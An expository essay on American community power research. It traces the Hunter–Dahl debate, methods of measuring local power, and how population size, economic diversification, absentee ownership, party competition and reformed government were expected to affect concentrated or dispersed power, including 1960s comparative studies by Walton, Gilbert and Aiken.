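# Which Features of a Community Go with Concentrated or Dispersed Power

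## Concentrated and dispersed local power, and the five features used to explain it

Community power research is the branch of sociology and political science that studies who makes the important decisions in a town or city, such as where a highway goes, which neighbourhoods are cleared, and what the schools can spend. It became a distinct field in the United States in the 1950s, and two books with opposite conclusions set its direction. In *Community Power Structure* (1953), the sociologist Floyd Hunter described Atlanta, under the name "Regional City", as a city where a small, stable group of businessmen settled the major questions among themselves. In *Who Governs?* (1961), the political scientist Robert Dahl described New Haven, Connecticut, as a city of shifting coalitions in which no such group was in charge.

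They may have disagreed because one of them was wrong, because their methods pushed each toward the answer he got, or because the cities really differed. If the cities differed, something about Atlanta and New Haven should explain why. From the mid-1960s, a number of researchers pursued this possibility by comparing dozens of towns and looking for the features that went with rule by a few.

### Atlanta and New Haven

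Hunter wanted to know where new policies came from. According to *Atlanta*, an essay by the sociologist G. William Domhoff that sides firmly with Hunter, they began as ideas among business friends at a meal or a club. The friends tried an idea on other "crowds" of businessmen, then took it to one of two private discussion groups, the 49 Club and the 101 Club. A committee might follow, and perhaps a story planted in the newspaper. Only then did the Chamber of Commerce or a civic organisation propose the policy in public. When Hunter asked the leaders to name the two main issues before the city, 23 of 26 mentioned a downtown growth plan, while Black leaders named schools and housing.

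Hunter doubted that a city of Atlanta's size had a single pyramid of power with a boss at the top, though readers often remember him as having found one. The banking crowd might lead on one issue and the utilities crowd on another, but nearly all of these men came from the same downtown business world.

Power had once been much more concentrated in Dahl's New Haven than in Hunter's Atlanta. Until about 1840, the same few patrician families held the wealth, education, pulpits and public offices. Then industry made new men rich, and later immigrants' votes put politicians of modest background into city hall. Dahl called the result "dispersed inequalities". People remained very unequal, but the richest no longer usually had the most votes or the best offices as well. He considered five ways leaders might coordinate in the 1950s and rejected only one, covert rule by "Economic Notables". The other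 four had all occurred in recent years. Before 1953, separate leaders ran separate fields and mostly left each other alone. A brief coalition of chieftains followed, and then Mayor Richard Lee built a grand coalition around his own office. During these years the two parties also fought each other.

Dahl granted that some communities seemed to have fitted the covert pattern in the past and that some might still. He also conceded, as the review *Democracy's Power Structure* points out, that New Haven's long-standing two-party competition was unusual. His history of New Haven is a good argument for looking at the features of cities, since power there went from concentrated to dispersed as the city's economy and electorate changed.

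Dahl let Domhoff read his interview transcripts for *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*. Dahl had written that none of the fifty prominent citizens he interviewed hinted at a secret cabal. Yet one informant, who worked for the city's Redevelopment Agency, placed the First New Haven National Bank "at the top of the power structure" and said that nothing happened without its support. One remark does not prove that the bank ran New Haven, and a bank that can block projects does not necessarily initiate them. Still, the two cities may have differed less than they appear to in the two books.

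### Concentrated and dispersed power

Power in a community is concentrated (or centralised) when a few people or groups, usually the same ones from issue to issue, decide most major local matters. It is dispersed (or decentralised) when many people or groups take part in decisions and different ones prevail on different issues.

Power can be dispersed and still be very unequal. Even in New Haven, Dahl found that only a small number of people had much direct influence, meaning that they successfully proposed or vetoed policies. The political scientist Robert Presthus joked that where sociologists found monopoly and called it elitism, political scientists found oligopoly and called it pluralism, a line Rice (1982) repeats in his review of the debate, *Who Rules in Local Communities*. To tell whether power is concentrated or dispersed, a researcher therefore has to compare several issues and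 see whether the few people who decide about redevelopment also decide about schools.

Researchers who compared many towns needed something finer than two boxes. The sociologist Michael Aiken sorted 31 communities into four types, which Aiken and Alford (1968), in *Community Structure and Mobilization*, list by name:

- Pyramidal: one cohesive group at the top decides most things, roughly as in Hunter's Atlanta.
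- Factional: two or more lasting blocs, say a business slate and a labour slate, fight over most issues.
- Coalitional: alliances form around an issue and re-form, with different members, for the next one.
- Amorphous: no lasting pattern of leadership exists at all.

Real towns can be hard to classify. Mayor Lee's New Haven sounds coalitional because it brought many interests together, but also rather pyramidal because Lee was at the centre of every alliance. Keisker (1972), in *A Description of the Informal Community Power Structure*, a dissertation on school taxes in Missouri suburbs, defines the amorphous type as a community where no group of leaders visibly dominates decisions. That could describe a town with thirty active groups or one where nobody decides much. Ranking the four types from most concentrated to most dispersed puts both towns at the same end.

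### Asking who is powerful, and watching who wins

The reputational method finds leaders by asking informants who is powerful. Hunter began with lists of 175 prominent people, drawn from sources such as the Chamber of Commerce and the League of Women Voters. Fourteen knowledgeable judges picked out the top names, and Hunter kept the 40 with the most votes and interviewed 27 of them. He asked those 27 who the real leaders were and let them name people who were not on his list, but only five outsiders got four or more nominations. The main objection to the method is that it measures opinions about power, which can be wrong, since an informant may confuse status or newspaper coverage with influence. The political scientist M. Kent Jennings studied Atlanta again in a 1964 book, which provides a partial check. His list of reputed influentials included 23 of Hunter's top 27, and he found that most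 people with a reputation for influence had exercised it on at least one of the issues he traced, so the reputations had some basis. This does not settle whether these people ran the city together. Rice cites Jennings as having found pluralism in Atlanta, while Domhoff cites the same book as a vindication of Hunter.

The decisional method finds leaders by tracing who took part and who prevailed in actual decisions. Dahl chose three areas (party nominations, urban redevelopment and public education), reconstructed what had happened in each, and recorded whose proposals went through and whose vetoes held. Domhoff, in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, sums up the difference between the two methods as "who stands out?" and "who wins?" The main objection to asking who wins came from Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who argued that power also works by keeping a matter from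 ever becoming an issue, which they called "non-decision-making". In Atlanta, for example, Black leaders wanted better schools and housing while the men on Hunter's list talked about growth. A researcher who traced only the large projects under way might have missed the Black leaders' agenda entirely. Raymond Wolfinger, a defender of the decisional method, replied that one can study events but not non-events. This is a reasonable reply, because there is no limit to the things that did not happen in a city.

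Sociologists tended to use the first method and political scientists the second. This raised the suspicion that the method had produced the finding, and researchers later tested whether it had.

### The five features

A structural feature is a property of the whole community, such as its size or form of government. If Hunter's businessmen were unusually sociable, that was a trait of the leaders and not a structural feature. The five features below interested researchers partly because they could look most of them up without spending a year in every town.

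Population size is the easiest feature to measure because it is available from the census. Most researchers expected power to be more dispersed in bigger places, which have more groups able to organise. The starting pair of cities shows the opposite pattern. Atlanta, where power was reported to be concentrated, had about 331,000 people in 1950, while New Haven, where it was reported to be dispersed, had about 160,000 a decade later.

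Economic diversification is the degree to which local jobs are spread over many industries and employers. Researchers expected that no one firm could dominate a diversified town. One way to measure diversification is to square each industry's share of local jobs, add up the squares and subtract the total from 1. A mill town with 80% of its jobs in textiles and 10% in each of two other industries scores 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34. A town with ten industries of equal size scores 0.90. The measure doesn't include ownership, so the second town would score 0.90 even if a single family owned firms in all ten industries.

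Absentee ownership means that corporations based elsewhere own the major local firms. It mattered because a manager sent by a distant head office might have little interest in town politics. A researcher can measure it by calculating what share of the jobs at the largest private employers is in firms with headquarters out of town. Dahl's list of New Haven's biggest property owners shows the kind of information needed. Olin Mathieson, a large industrial company, had bought the city's gun maker, the Winchester Repeating Arms Company, while A. C. Gilbert was still family-owned.

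A town has party competition when it regularly holds local elections that more than one organised party or slate can win. The idea was that a party out of office has a reason to rally people whom the governing group ignores. Possible measures include the winner's average margin over several mayoral elections, or the number of times control of city hall changed hands in twenty years. The results must be local, because a city can split evenly in presidential elections even if one party never loses city hall.

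Reformed government has three parts. A city manager, a professional hired by the council, runs the departments in place of a strong elected mayor. Nonpartisan ballots list candidates without party labels. In at-large elections, the whole city votes on every council seat, instead of each ward electing its own member. The simplest measure of reform is the number of these parts a city has, from 0 to 3. Researchers expected reform to concentrate power, and one reason is that at-large elections can leave a minority group without a seat. For example, an immigrant community might make up 60% of two wards, in a city with nine wards of equal size, and live nowhere else. It can win two of the nine seats under ward elections, but it has only about 13% of the city-wide vote, so it wins no at-large seats if other voters oppose its candidates.

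The last two features overlap, because a nonpartisan ballot removes the party labels that researchers ordinarily use to measure party competition. Candidates can still run in organised slates without those labels.

### Correlation, control, and why fifty cities are only fifty

After scoring every town in a sample for size, the other features and how dispersed its power is, a researcher usually calculates a correlation coefficient. This number, written r, runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two measures rise and fall together. To calculate it, the researcher expresses each town's two values as distances above or below the average, in units of the typical spread (the standard deviation), multiplies the two distances, and averages the products over all the towns. If towns above average in size are mostly also above average in dispersion, r is positive. If the two have no straight-line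 relation, r is near zero.

Aiken (1969), in *Community Power and Community Mobilization*, complained that people debating community power had seldom asked what difference it made to a town who held power. In his 31 communities, those with more dispersed power had obtained more federal money for poverty programmes, urban renewal and low-rent housing. Aiken and Alford report the correlations as ranging from .16 to .43. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, which here is 3% to 18%. They call the relationship relatively weak, which seems fair.

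A correlation between two things can also come from a third. Big cities tend to have more varied economies, so if size disperses power, diversification will correlate with dispersed power even if it has no effect of its own. Controlling for size means checking whether the relation holds among cities of similar size. Suppose diversification correlates .30 with dispersion, size correlates .50 with dispersion, and size correlates .60 with diversification. The formula for a partial correlation starts by subtracting the product of the second and third numbers from the first. Here that gives .30 - (.50 × .60) = 0, so the correlation between diversification and dispersion is zero once size is controlled.

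To study several features at once, researchers use regression, which predicts the outcome from a weighted sum of the features. Each weight estimates how much the outcome changes when that feature changes and the others stay the same. Aiken and Alford used regression to study the 676 American cities with more than 25,000 people in 1960. Bigger and older cities had secured more federal poverty money per head, and this remained true after regression removed the effects of the other variables. But regression can remove only the effects of variables that researchers have measured, so the effect of an unmeasured cause can look like the effect of a feature correlated with it.

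All these calculations use the city as the unit of analysis. Hunter interviewed 27 of his top leaders, 34 leaders of the black community and 14 planners and welfare workers, and Dahl interviewed about fifty people. These roughly 125 interviews provide only two observations, Atlanta and New Haven. More interviews would make each observation more accurate but would not add a third. With only two cities, any feature on which they differ, such as size, region, party competition or the presence of Yale, fits the difference in their power structures perfectly.

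Fifty cities are much better than two but still few. In a random sample of 50, chance alone would produce a correlation of about .28 or larger only one time in twenty. For Aiken's 31 communities that threshold is about .36, which his highest figure exceeds and his lowest falls far below. For 676 cities it drops to about .08, but nobody had interviewed the leaders of that many cities, so Aiken and Alford had no direct measure of who held power. They instead treated a city's size and age as crude indicators of how many centres of power it contained.

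## Before 1966: why researchers expected these features to matter

Aiken and Alford needed a reason to expect bigger cities to have more centres of power before they could treat a city's size as a sign of how many it had. Researchers took such reasons, for size and for the other four features, mostly from studies of single towns published between the 1930s and the early 1960s. A study of one town can suggest why a feature matters but can't show that it matters elsewhere. Each of the five features also had a sensible argument for the opposite effect.

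By 1962 sociologists were stating these reasons as hypotheses. *Current trends in comparative community studies* (Swanson 1962) includes David Rogers's framework and hypotheses for comparing local political systems, and a chapter by Marshall Goldstein on absentee ownership and "monolithic" power. Towns run by a single group were commonly called monolithic.

### Population size

A small town has few positions of influence, and the same people tend to fill several of them. In a 1971 comparison of two rural communities in southern Ohio, Given and Mitchell found that people in one, which they called Riverview, kept naming the same six residents as influential. All six were officers or board members of a local bank, business or hospital. Someone who wanted both a loan and a new clinic would probably have dealt with the same few people.

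A larger population can support a second bank, a union with a paid organiser, and a newspaper independent of the local banker's family. Each has its own members or money, so it can back or block a proposal without the banker's consent. Leaders also specialise, because running a big city's hospital leaves little time for the school board. The number of possible alliances also grows faster than the number of groups. Five groups can form 10 different pairs and twenty can form 190, which makes it hard for anyone to control all the deals.

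Research on small towns fit this account. Given and Mitchell cite three earlier studies of small rural communities, including Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's 1958 book on a town in upstate New York. In each, a few people controlled many areas of local life.

But a big city also has more to coordinate. A freeway may need the consent of a dozen agencies and several large landowners, and few people are in a position to get it. The sociologist Robert Schulze thought that societies need centres of control more as their parts become more specialised. *Economic Dominance and Community Power in a Middle-Sized City* (Clelland, 1960), a study of Lansing, Michigan, quotes him and reviews earlier research. The review includes "Pacific City", a large American city where Delbert Miller found that businessmen made up two-thirds of the most influential people and settled major decisions behind the scenes.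 In Bristol, England, Miller found that businessmen made up only a quarter of the top group, so the country may matter more than the size of the city.

Both arguments about size could be true at once. Many groups might take part in a city's ordinary decisions while a few people settle the largest ones. A researcher's conclusion about how concentrated power was would then depend on which decisions he studied.

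### One employer or many

In a one-employer town, such as a mill town, even people who don't work for the employer depend on it. The grocer needs the mill workers' business, the bank holds their mortgages, and the town needs the mill's taxes. People who oppose the mill therefore risk their own living and perhaps their neighbours', and most of them know this without being warned. In a town with fifty employers, a worker who loses one job can look for another, and the grocer has other customers.

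A 1973 article in The New York Review of Books described an unusually open case in Saint Marys, Georgia, where nearly all of the 1,800 wage earners worked for the Gilman Paper Company or its business allies. Gilman interests also controlled the city council and the town's only bank. When a local doctor, Carl Drury, ran for state representative against a candidate Gilman backed, an assistant personnel manager at the mill reported that his boss had told him to find out who would vote for Drury so the company could fire them. The assistant manager refused and quit. Another worker said he had a wife, three children and a mortgage, and would not risk them to spite the mill. Drury won the county-wide vote anyway, and afterwards some of his supporters lost jobs or business. So an employer able to punish its opponents could still lose to them, at least in an election that reached beyond the town.

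Time's *Company Towns, 1956* (1956) reported that the old subservience of mill hand to boss had almost disappeared, because industry had learned that output was higher where employees were proud to live. The New York Review article put the number of Americans still living in company towns at about five million. The article argued for curbs on corporations, a purpose that favored choosing the worst towns as examples. Living in a company town also doesn't necessarily mean living under the company's control, and neither publication measured how often employers used their power over residents.

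A single employer might even make opposition easier to organise, because its workers share a boss and a set of grievances, whereas workers spread across fifty small firms may never meet. James McKee studied organised labour's role in decisions in "Steelport", a middle-sized industrial city. Clelland's review lists Steelport both among places where the economically powerful predominated and among those where executives of outside-owned firms had withdrawn from open politics or met a counterweight, so even a published case was evidently hard to classify.

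Diversification might also fail to divide the business community. Domhoff argues in *Power at the Local Level* that local power rests with a "growth coalition" of people who profit when land is used more intensively. A bank, a department store, a landlord and a newspaper are in different industries, but all of them gain when more people move to town. A city run by such a coalition could still score as diversified. The theory dates from the 1970s, but Hunter's earlier description of Atlanta fits it.

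### Firms owned from elsewhere

Schulze's study of Ypsilanti, Michigan, published in 1958 with the city under the name "Cibola", became the standard account of how outside ownership changes a town. In the nineteenth century the owners of the largest local businesses had also held public office and sat on each other's boards. Schulze attributed their withdrawal from public life to three changes in the economy, as Clelland reports:

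1. Local factories began to sell directly to a few large manufacturers elsewhere, so their most important relationships were now outside the town.
2. Outside corporations opened more and more branch plants in the area.
3. The web of shared directorships that had tied local business leaders together came apart.

By the 1950s, the five largest firms all had outside owners. Schulze identified 17 "economic dominants", the people in the top positions of the biggest businesses and banks. He then asked the heads of voluntary associations to name the town's outstanding leaders, and they named only two of the 17. When he reconstructed several recent decisions, he found that the leaders they had named, mostly middle-class businessmen and professionals, had been the most influential. The managers of the outside firms mostly did not get involved. Schulze called this split between economic and public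 leadership "bifurcation".

A branch manager might behave like this because head office decides on his promotion, his posting may last only a few years, and a local quarrel can only hurt his career. The New York Review article mentions a survey that asked community leaders in three cities whether branch managers were more or less interested in the community than local businessmen were. A majority in each city said less (95%, 79% and 57%), though these are the opinions of other leaders, some of whom may have resented the newcomers.

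This account alone would suggest that outside ownership disperses power, because the richest people in town no longer rule it. Schulze, however, thought that the corporations still had power but reserved it for vetoes, and that the public leaders, with no strong base of their own, had lost the initiative. A researcher who recorded who took part in decisions would therefore find power in Ypsilanti fairly dispersed, while one who asked whose objection could stop a project would find it rather concentrated.

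A manager may not need to use a veto. Domhoff argues that an industrial corporation has power over a city because it can leave, which makes local leaders eager to satisfy it. According to the New York Review article, whenever Savannah, Georgia, considered stricter rules, the city was intimidated by the fear that the Union Camp paper company would move away. The corporation may also have little to object to. Domhoff notes elsewhere on his site that General Motors doesn't care how many people live in a city where it has a branch plant, but its executives generally sympathise with the local businessmen who do care.

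In 1956, Roland Pellegrin and Charles Coates found outside managers in a much more visible role. In "Bigtown", their name for Baton Rouge, Louisiana, executives of absentee-owned corporations made up most of the local elite. Clelland reads the study as showing that a power vacuum drew these men in more than their own wishes did, and that they generally worked for the good of the community while looking after their companies' interests. The Ypsilanti study also describes weak local leadership, but the managers there left others to deal with it.

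Several things about Ypsilanti could explain the difference. It was a small city 30 miles from Detroit, and executives could find better housing elsewhere. During the Second World War a giant defence plant opened two miles outside the city limits, and the population more than doubled in less than three years. Clelland thought it would be hard to match these conditions in another town and chose Lansing as a more normal place for a test. Lansing was a state capital of about 100,000 people, 85 miles from Detroit. Absentee-owned corporations employed 60% of the wage earners in a 1950-51 sample, and General Motors alone had nearly half of the area's 29,394 manufacturing jobs.

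Clelland combed tax rolls and business directories to identify Lansing's economic dominants in each period since 1859. For the 1940s and 1950s, an industrial or commercial firm counted as dominant if it had at least 250 employees or property assessed at $750,000. The share of dominants who held public office had fallen over the century, as in Ypsilanti, but more slowly and less completely. Lansing's dominants, unlike Ypsilanti's, were well represented among the current public leaders, and those who were public leaders were among the most influential people on the issues Clelland reconstructed. He put this down to Lansing's greater independence and steadier growth, and to government's small part in community decisions. He also used a panel of expert judges to name the public leaders, while Schulze had asked the heads of associations, who may have been quicker to think of active joiners than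 of a plant manager with a veto. Either way, heavy outside ownership didn't always drive business leaders out of local affairs.

Given and Mitchell raise a further possibility, drawing on the sociologist Roland Warren's writing about local units that answer to a headquarters elsewhere. When decisions move to the headquarters, the town loses some of its autonomy, and local power might then be widely dispersed because there is less left to decide. For example, a council might have nine independent-minded members and open debates but no vote on a plant closure that is the town's most important event of the decade.

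Much of the early concern about outside firms was about how they affected a town's quality of life. *Small business and civic welfare* (Mills and Ulmer, 1946), a report to a Senate committee, compared three pairs of cities. In each pair, a few big absentee-owned firms provided most of the industrial jobs in one city, while many smaller local firms made up the economy of the other. According to the New York Review article, the small-business cities had better-built homes and cheaper municipal services, and more than twice as many of their people earned over $10,000. Mills concluded that big business tended to lower civic welfare. *Big Business and Community Welfare* (Lyson, 2006) later found a similar pattern in manufacturing counties. But Irving Fowler's 1958 study of 30 small cities in New York State found that outside ownership, if anything, went with higher welfare.

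These comparisons are little help in determining who held power. A town may have poor parks because a corporation dominates the council and keeps taxes down, or because the people with money have no interest in leading. Clelland found writers on both sides of this question. Mills and Ulmer described the corporations as dominant and harmful, while W. Lloyd Warner and J. O. Low, who studied "Yankee City", thought the harm came from the corporations' withdrawal. Mills later came to stress withdrawal too. Goldstein's 1962 subtitle was "Two Questions for Community Studies", and it seems better to ask separately how much of a town outsiders own and whether one group runs it.

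### Parties and people without money

Rich people can influence a city government between elections through donations, loans and friendships. Poor people have votes, but a single vote has little effect until someone combines it with others. Parties do this by registering voters, bringing them to the polls, and giving them a label to look for on the ballot. Domhoff cites the Socialist Party as an example. By 1912 it had elected about 1,200 members to office in 340 American cities, including 79 mayors.

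Competition matters because a party that is sure of winning can ignore people. Suppose 20,000 people vote and the governing party wins by 10,200 to 9,800. If 201 of its voters switch sides, it loses, so even a small neighbourhood association is worth courting. If the margin is 14,000 to 6,000, the opposition needs 4,001 voters to switch, and the governing party can safely ignore the association. By this reasoning, close elections disperse power because politicians have to bargain with more groups. Dahl's account of immigrant voters in New Haven fits this.

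Competition between parties may not disperse power, because a party can itself be a small group of powerful people. A boss who controls nominations, city jobs and contracts can decide most things that matter, and a town with two such parties may just have two bosses. Both parties may also have the same backers. Domhoff, a critic of local business elites, says that they very often joined the party machines as financial supporters. Voters could then replace the mayor without changing who influenced the office.

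Agger and Goldrich (1958), in *Community Power Structures and Partisanship*, complained that no recent study of community power had concentrated on its relation to party politics. They compared two towns in the Far West, "Valley City" and "Boomtown", in 1953-54. Valley City had about 2,000 adults, and its local elections were legally nonpartisan, but Agger and Goldrich still had to deal with what they call "the informal Republican organization of Main Street". Clelland lists Valley City among the towns where the economically powerful predominated, and Boomtown among those where they possibly didn't. As with Atlanta and New Haven, two towns are too few to show that party politics made the difference.

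### Breaking the bosses

The people who designed reformed government thought it would take power away from a few men. As they saw it, a ward boss traded jobs and favours for votes. The votes gave him control of a council seat, and with enough seats the machine controlled the city's payroll, which gave it more jobs to hand out. They expected that city-wide elections would make one ward's votes too few to win a seat, nonpartisan ballots would remove the party ticket, and a professional manager would hire on merit. The National Municipal League, founded in 1894 after a conference of reformers from 21 cities, wrote these ideas into a model city charter.

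Critics described the same chain of effects from the viewpoint of poorer residents. The boss's favours were also a way for an immigrant labourer to get something from city hall. A city-wide candidate needs money and a well-known name, and without a party label he has to pay to become known. Domhoff adds that reformers often abolished council salaries, so people of average means couldn't afford to serve. The model charters also made it hard to remove a manager, because five of the seven council members had to agree, so any three could protect him. Managers could favour businessmen without being told to, because training programmes and their professional association taught them a common, efficiency-minded outlook. In 1935 the association got two-thirds of its operating revenue from the Rockefeller Foundation.

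Domhoff thinks that weakening the machines and the Socialists was part of the purpose of reform, and he quotes the historian Francis Parkman complaining in 1878 that the vote had put an "ignorant proletariat" in power. Parkman's complaint shows that some well-to-do reformers, though not necessarily all, thought this way, and the effects of reform could have differed from anyone's intentions. The two sides agree that reform weakened ward politicians, but they dispute whether power passed to the public and its trained officials or to local business.

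Concentrated power could also have led to reformed government, instead of resulting from it. Reformers had the most trouble in big eastern and midwestern cities, where strong party machines opposed them. A reform charter could pass more easily where business already dominated, and such a town would have both reformed government and concentrated power even if the charter had no effect on who held power.

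| Feature | Main expectation | Rival expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger population | More dispersed power: there are more organised groups, and leaders specialise | More concentrated power: large projects need coordination that few people can provide |
| More diversified economy | More dispersed power: no employer can threaten most people's living | Little change, or more concentrated power: firms unite around growth, and workers are harder to organise |
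| More absentee ownership | More dispersed power: outside managers leave local politics to others | More concentrated power: outside managers fill a vacuum, or set limits by veto or the threat to leave |
| More party competition | More dispersed power: parties need the votes of people without money | More concentrated power: bosses control nominations, or the same businesses pay for both parties |
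| Reformed government | More concentrated power: money and a well-known name count for more, which favours business | More dispersed power: bosses lose the ward votes and city jobs they depend on |

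## 1966 to 1970: turning published town studies into samples

Testing these expectations required data on dozens of towns, and studying a single town could take a researcher a year or more. By the mid-1960s, though, other people had already done much of this work. Given and Mitchell cite a count of more than 559 studies of community power. Many publications in this literature were criticism or dealt with only one part of local politics, but several dozen described who ran a whole town.

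Secondary analysis means coding published case studies into variables and testing relations across them, without visiting the towns again. John Walton, Claire Gilbert and Michael Aiken each built a sample this way between 1966 and 1970.

### How a town study becomes a row of numbers

The analyst starts with a rule for choosing studies, such as "American towns, and at least two local issues described". Take an invented book from 1957 about an invented town of 40,000 people, Carver Falls. Its author traced three decisions:

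- A furniture manufacturer, a banker and the newspaper's publisher planned a new hospital and raised the money for it.
- The same three men wanted a small school bond. Parents and teachers campaigned for one twice as large and won.
- Downtown merchants quarrelled over a parking garage until the council dropped it. The three men stayed out.

The coder must now classify Carver Falls as pyramidal, factional, coalitional or amorphous. One coder might call it pyramidal because the same trio was active on the two biggest issues, while another might call it coalitional because the trio won only once. A written rule helps, such as requiring a group to prevail on at least two-thirds of the issues to count as dominant. Under that rule Carver Falls isn't pyramidal, and it isn't factional because it has no lasting blocs. It is coalitional, or 3 on a scale from 1 (pyramidal) to 4 (amorphous).

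The rule can't correct for the original author's choices. If the author had traced only the hospital, the trio would have won every time and the town would score 1. Real studies involve similar choices. In Riverview, one of Given and Mitchell's Ohio communities, the six "reputed influentials" were the people whom at least four of the 18 respondents named. They had 13, 10, 10, 8, 8 and 4 mentions, so a cutoff of ten would have left three. Someone coding the study years later has to work with the cutoff originally chosen.

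The next step is to score the town's features. Suppose half of Carver Falls's factory jobs are in furniture, 20% each in food and machinery, and 10% in printing, which gives it a diversification score of 0.66. Firms headquartered elsewhere account for 2,400 of the 6,000 jobs at the five largest employers, so absentee ownership is 40%. Control of city hall has changed parties twice in five elections, so the town counts as competitive. It has a city manager and at-large elections but still uses party ballots, so it scores 2 out of 3 on reform.

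The census gives the population of every town in the sample, but the coder may know who owns a town's firms only if the town study reports it, and authors tend to mention what they think matters. Suppose ownership has no effect on power. Thirty towns have mostly outside-owned firms, thirty have mostly local ones, and power is dispersed in fifteen towns of each group. In the towns with outside firms, all fifteen authors who found dispersed power mentioned ownership, because they had seen outside managers withdraw from town affairs. Only five of the fifteen who found concentrated power mentioned it. The coder then sees twenty towns with outside firms, of which fifteen (75%) have dispersed power. If authors mentioned local ownership equally often whether power was concentrated or dispersed, the figure for towns with local firms stays at 50%, so the missing data have created a 25-point gap. Missing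 data could also hide a real gap, since an author like Pellegrin or Coates, who found outside executives running Baton Rouge, had every reason to mention ownership as well.

Once the rows are complete, the analyst counts towns. Here is an invented sample of 40.

| | Dispersed power | Concentrated power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More absentee ownership | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Less absentee ownership | 8 | 12 | 20 |

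Power is dispersed in 70% of the first group and 40% of the second. But randomly splitting the 40 power scores into two groups of twenty would produce a gap of 30 points or more, in either direction, about one time in nine.

Controlling for size makes the results more sensitive to how a single town is scored. If the analyst splits both groups evenly into larger and smaller towns, each of the four new groups has ten towns, so changing the score of one town like Carver Falls moves a percentage by ten points. Controlling for several features at once soon leaves too few towns to compare.

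### Walton: ties to the outside

Walton's "Substance and Artifact" appeared in the *American Journal of Sociology* in January 1966. Given and Mitchell describe it as a review of 33 studies involving 55 communities. In the title, "substance" refers to real differences between towns, and "artifact" to differences that the researchers produced themselves. Rice quotes Walton as concluding that a researcher's discipline tended to determine the method, which tended to determine how the researcher described power in the town.

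Contrary to the most common expectation, Walton found that neither population size nor economic diversity was clearly related to how dispersed power was. Power did tend to be more dispersed in towns with absentee-owned firms and in towns with party competition.

Walton offered an explanation in *The vertical axis of community organization and the structure of power* (Walton and Warren, 1967), which the journal printed with a note by Roland Warren. The idea in the title was Warren's. A town's vertical pattern consists of the ties between its local units and larger systems outside it. Given and Mitchell's examples are the branch plant of an absentee-owned corporation and a local health organisation that belongs to a national one. The horizontal pattern consists of the ties among local units, such as a banker's seat on the hospital board.

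Absentee ownership and party competition can both be signs of strong vertical ties. In a town where one family owns the mill, the bank and most of the land, anyone who wants to oppose the family needs money, information and some protection from being fired, and the family controls the local supply of all three. A state party can send an organiser and campaign funds. A branch plant can pay wages that don't depend on the family, and its manager can support a new hospital without asking the family's banker. The family may be as rich as before, but it now has rivals. Size and diversity needn't have this effect, because the resources of a large town with many industries can still all pass through the same local circle.

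Walton's account, in which outside ties bring in new competitors, differs from Schulze's account of Ypsilanti, where power looked dispersed because the economic leaders had withdrawn from public life. Counting the groups active in local decisions before and after the outside firms arrive could distinguish the two. Withdrawal should leave about the same number of groups, minus the old elite, while new competition should add some. A single score for how dispersed power is can be the same in either case.

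Party competition also partly overlaps with the distribution of power it is supposed to explain. If the blocs in a factional town are the local Republicans and Democrats, a coder who reads about their fights learns both that the town has party competition and that it isn't pyramidal, so some relation between the two is almost guaranteed. A coder could avoid this by measuring competition from election returns and power only from issues outside elections, such as the hospital in Carver Falls. Blocs that competed for votes might still compete over hospitals, but the relation would then be a finding about the town rather than a result of the definitions.

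Walton's failure to find a relation with size is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If size and dispersed power correlate at .20 across American towns, a random sample of 55 would produce a correlation large enough to pass the usual one-in-twenty test only about three times in ten. His result counts against a strong effect of size, but he could easily have missed a modest one. This problem affects his positive results less, though they are more vulnerable to bias from what researchers chose to write about.

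*Community structure and leadership structure*, a later thesis that partly replicated two comparative studies from 1971 and 1972, did find significant correlations between population size and decentralised leadership across 39 communities. Its best predictor, however, was an index of reformed government, which went with less decentralised leadership. The thesis concludes that researchers had perhaps overemphasised demographic features.

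Walton returned to the literature in 1970 with "A Systematic Survey of Community Power Research", a chapter in *The Structure of Community Power*, a collection that Aiken edited with Paul Mott. A longer list of published studies helps with the problem of small numbers, but it doesn't change how the towns were chosen. The one-in-twenty test assumes a random sample, and researchers had chosen these towns because they found them convenient or interesting. Neither Atlanta nor New Haven was chosen at random, and New Haven was an easy choice for Dahl because he taught at Yale.

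### Gilbert: 166 communities over four decades

Gilbert assembled three times as many communities as Walton had in 1966 and reported on them in *Some trends in community politics* (Gilbert, 1967), which appeared in the same issue as Walton's article on the vertical axis. Her data are archived and available to anyone at a member institution of the archive. The archive's description, *Comparative Study of Community Power Research, 1920-1964* (Gilbert, 2008), gives a good idea of what she thought worth recording.

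Much of Gilbert's coding concerns the research rather than the town. She recorded how each researcher collected data and gained entry to the community, what model of power they used, how many issues the study covered, and whether someone else could repeat the work. She also recorded the researchers' sex, the universities they had attended and their motives. With these records, an analyst who finds a relation between city size and power can check whether it holds among the careful studies alone. If it appears only among the less careful ones, it probably came from the researchers rather than the towns.

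Gilbert coded each town's type of local government, electoral system and dominant party, and the roles of experts, elite groups, voters and minorities. She also coded how communities resolved conflicts and where new ideas came from. The census supplied population, growth, age, race, foreign birth and education.

These variables cover some of the five features better than others. They include size, form of government and the party that dominates a town. The dominant party is not quite the same as party competition, since it may win narrowly or easily. The economic variables in the description are about income, such as the share of people earning under $2,000 in 1950 or over $10,000 in 1960. The description lists no measure of how varied a town's industries were or who owned them, the features on which Walton's results were most surprising.

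The town studies date from 1920 to 1964, but the income figures are for 1950 and 1960. Muncie, Indiana, which Robert and Helen Lynd studied in the 1920s under the name "Middletown", grew from about 37,000 people in 1920 to about 69,000 in 1960. A coder can relate the Lynds' description of power to Muncie's size by using the earlier census, but Gilbert's variables provide median income only from a generation later. A town's form of government may also have changed, for example if it adopted a city manager between the study and the date of the yearbook in which the coder looks up its charter.

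Because the studies span many years, an analyst can ask whether power in American towns became more dispersed over time, which the studies of Atlanta and New Haven could not answer for the country. Comparing early studies with late ones can mislead, however, because researchers' methods were changing too. Hunter's book made the reputational method popular after 1953, and Dahl's did the same for the decisional method after 1961. Suppose reputational studies find concentrated power in 60% of towns and decisional studies find it in 30%, whatever the decade. If the reputational share of studies drops from four-fifths in one period to two-fifths in the next, with the rest decisional, the share of towns found to have concentrated power falls from 54% to 42%, though no town has changed.

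Studies of one town at two dates would be better evidence of a trend, if the researchers used the same method both times. Dahl's history of New Haven comes close, since one researcher covered the patricians, the industrialists and the politicians. Schulze and Clelland did something similar for business leaders in Ypsilanti and Lansing. Such histories were much rarer than studies of a single moment.

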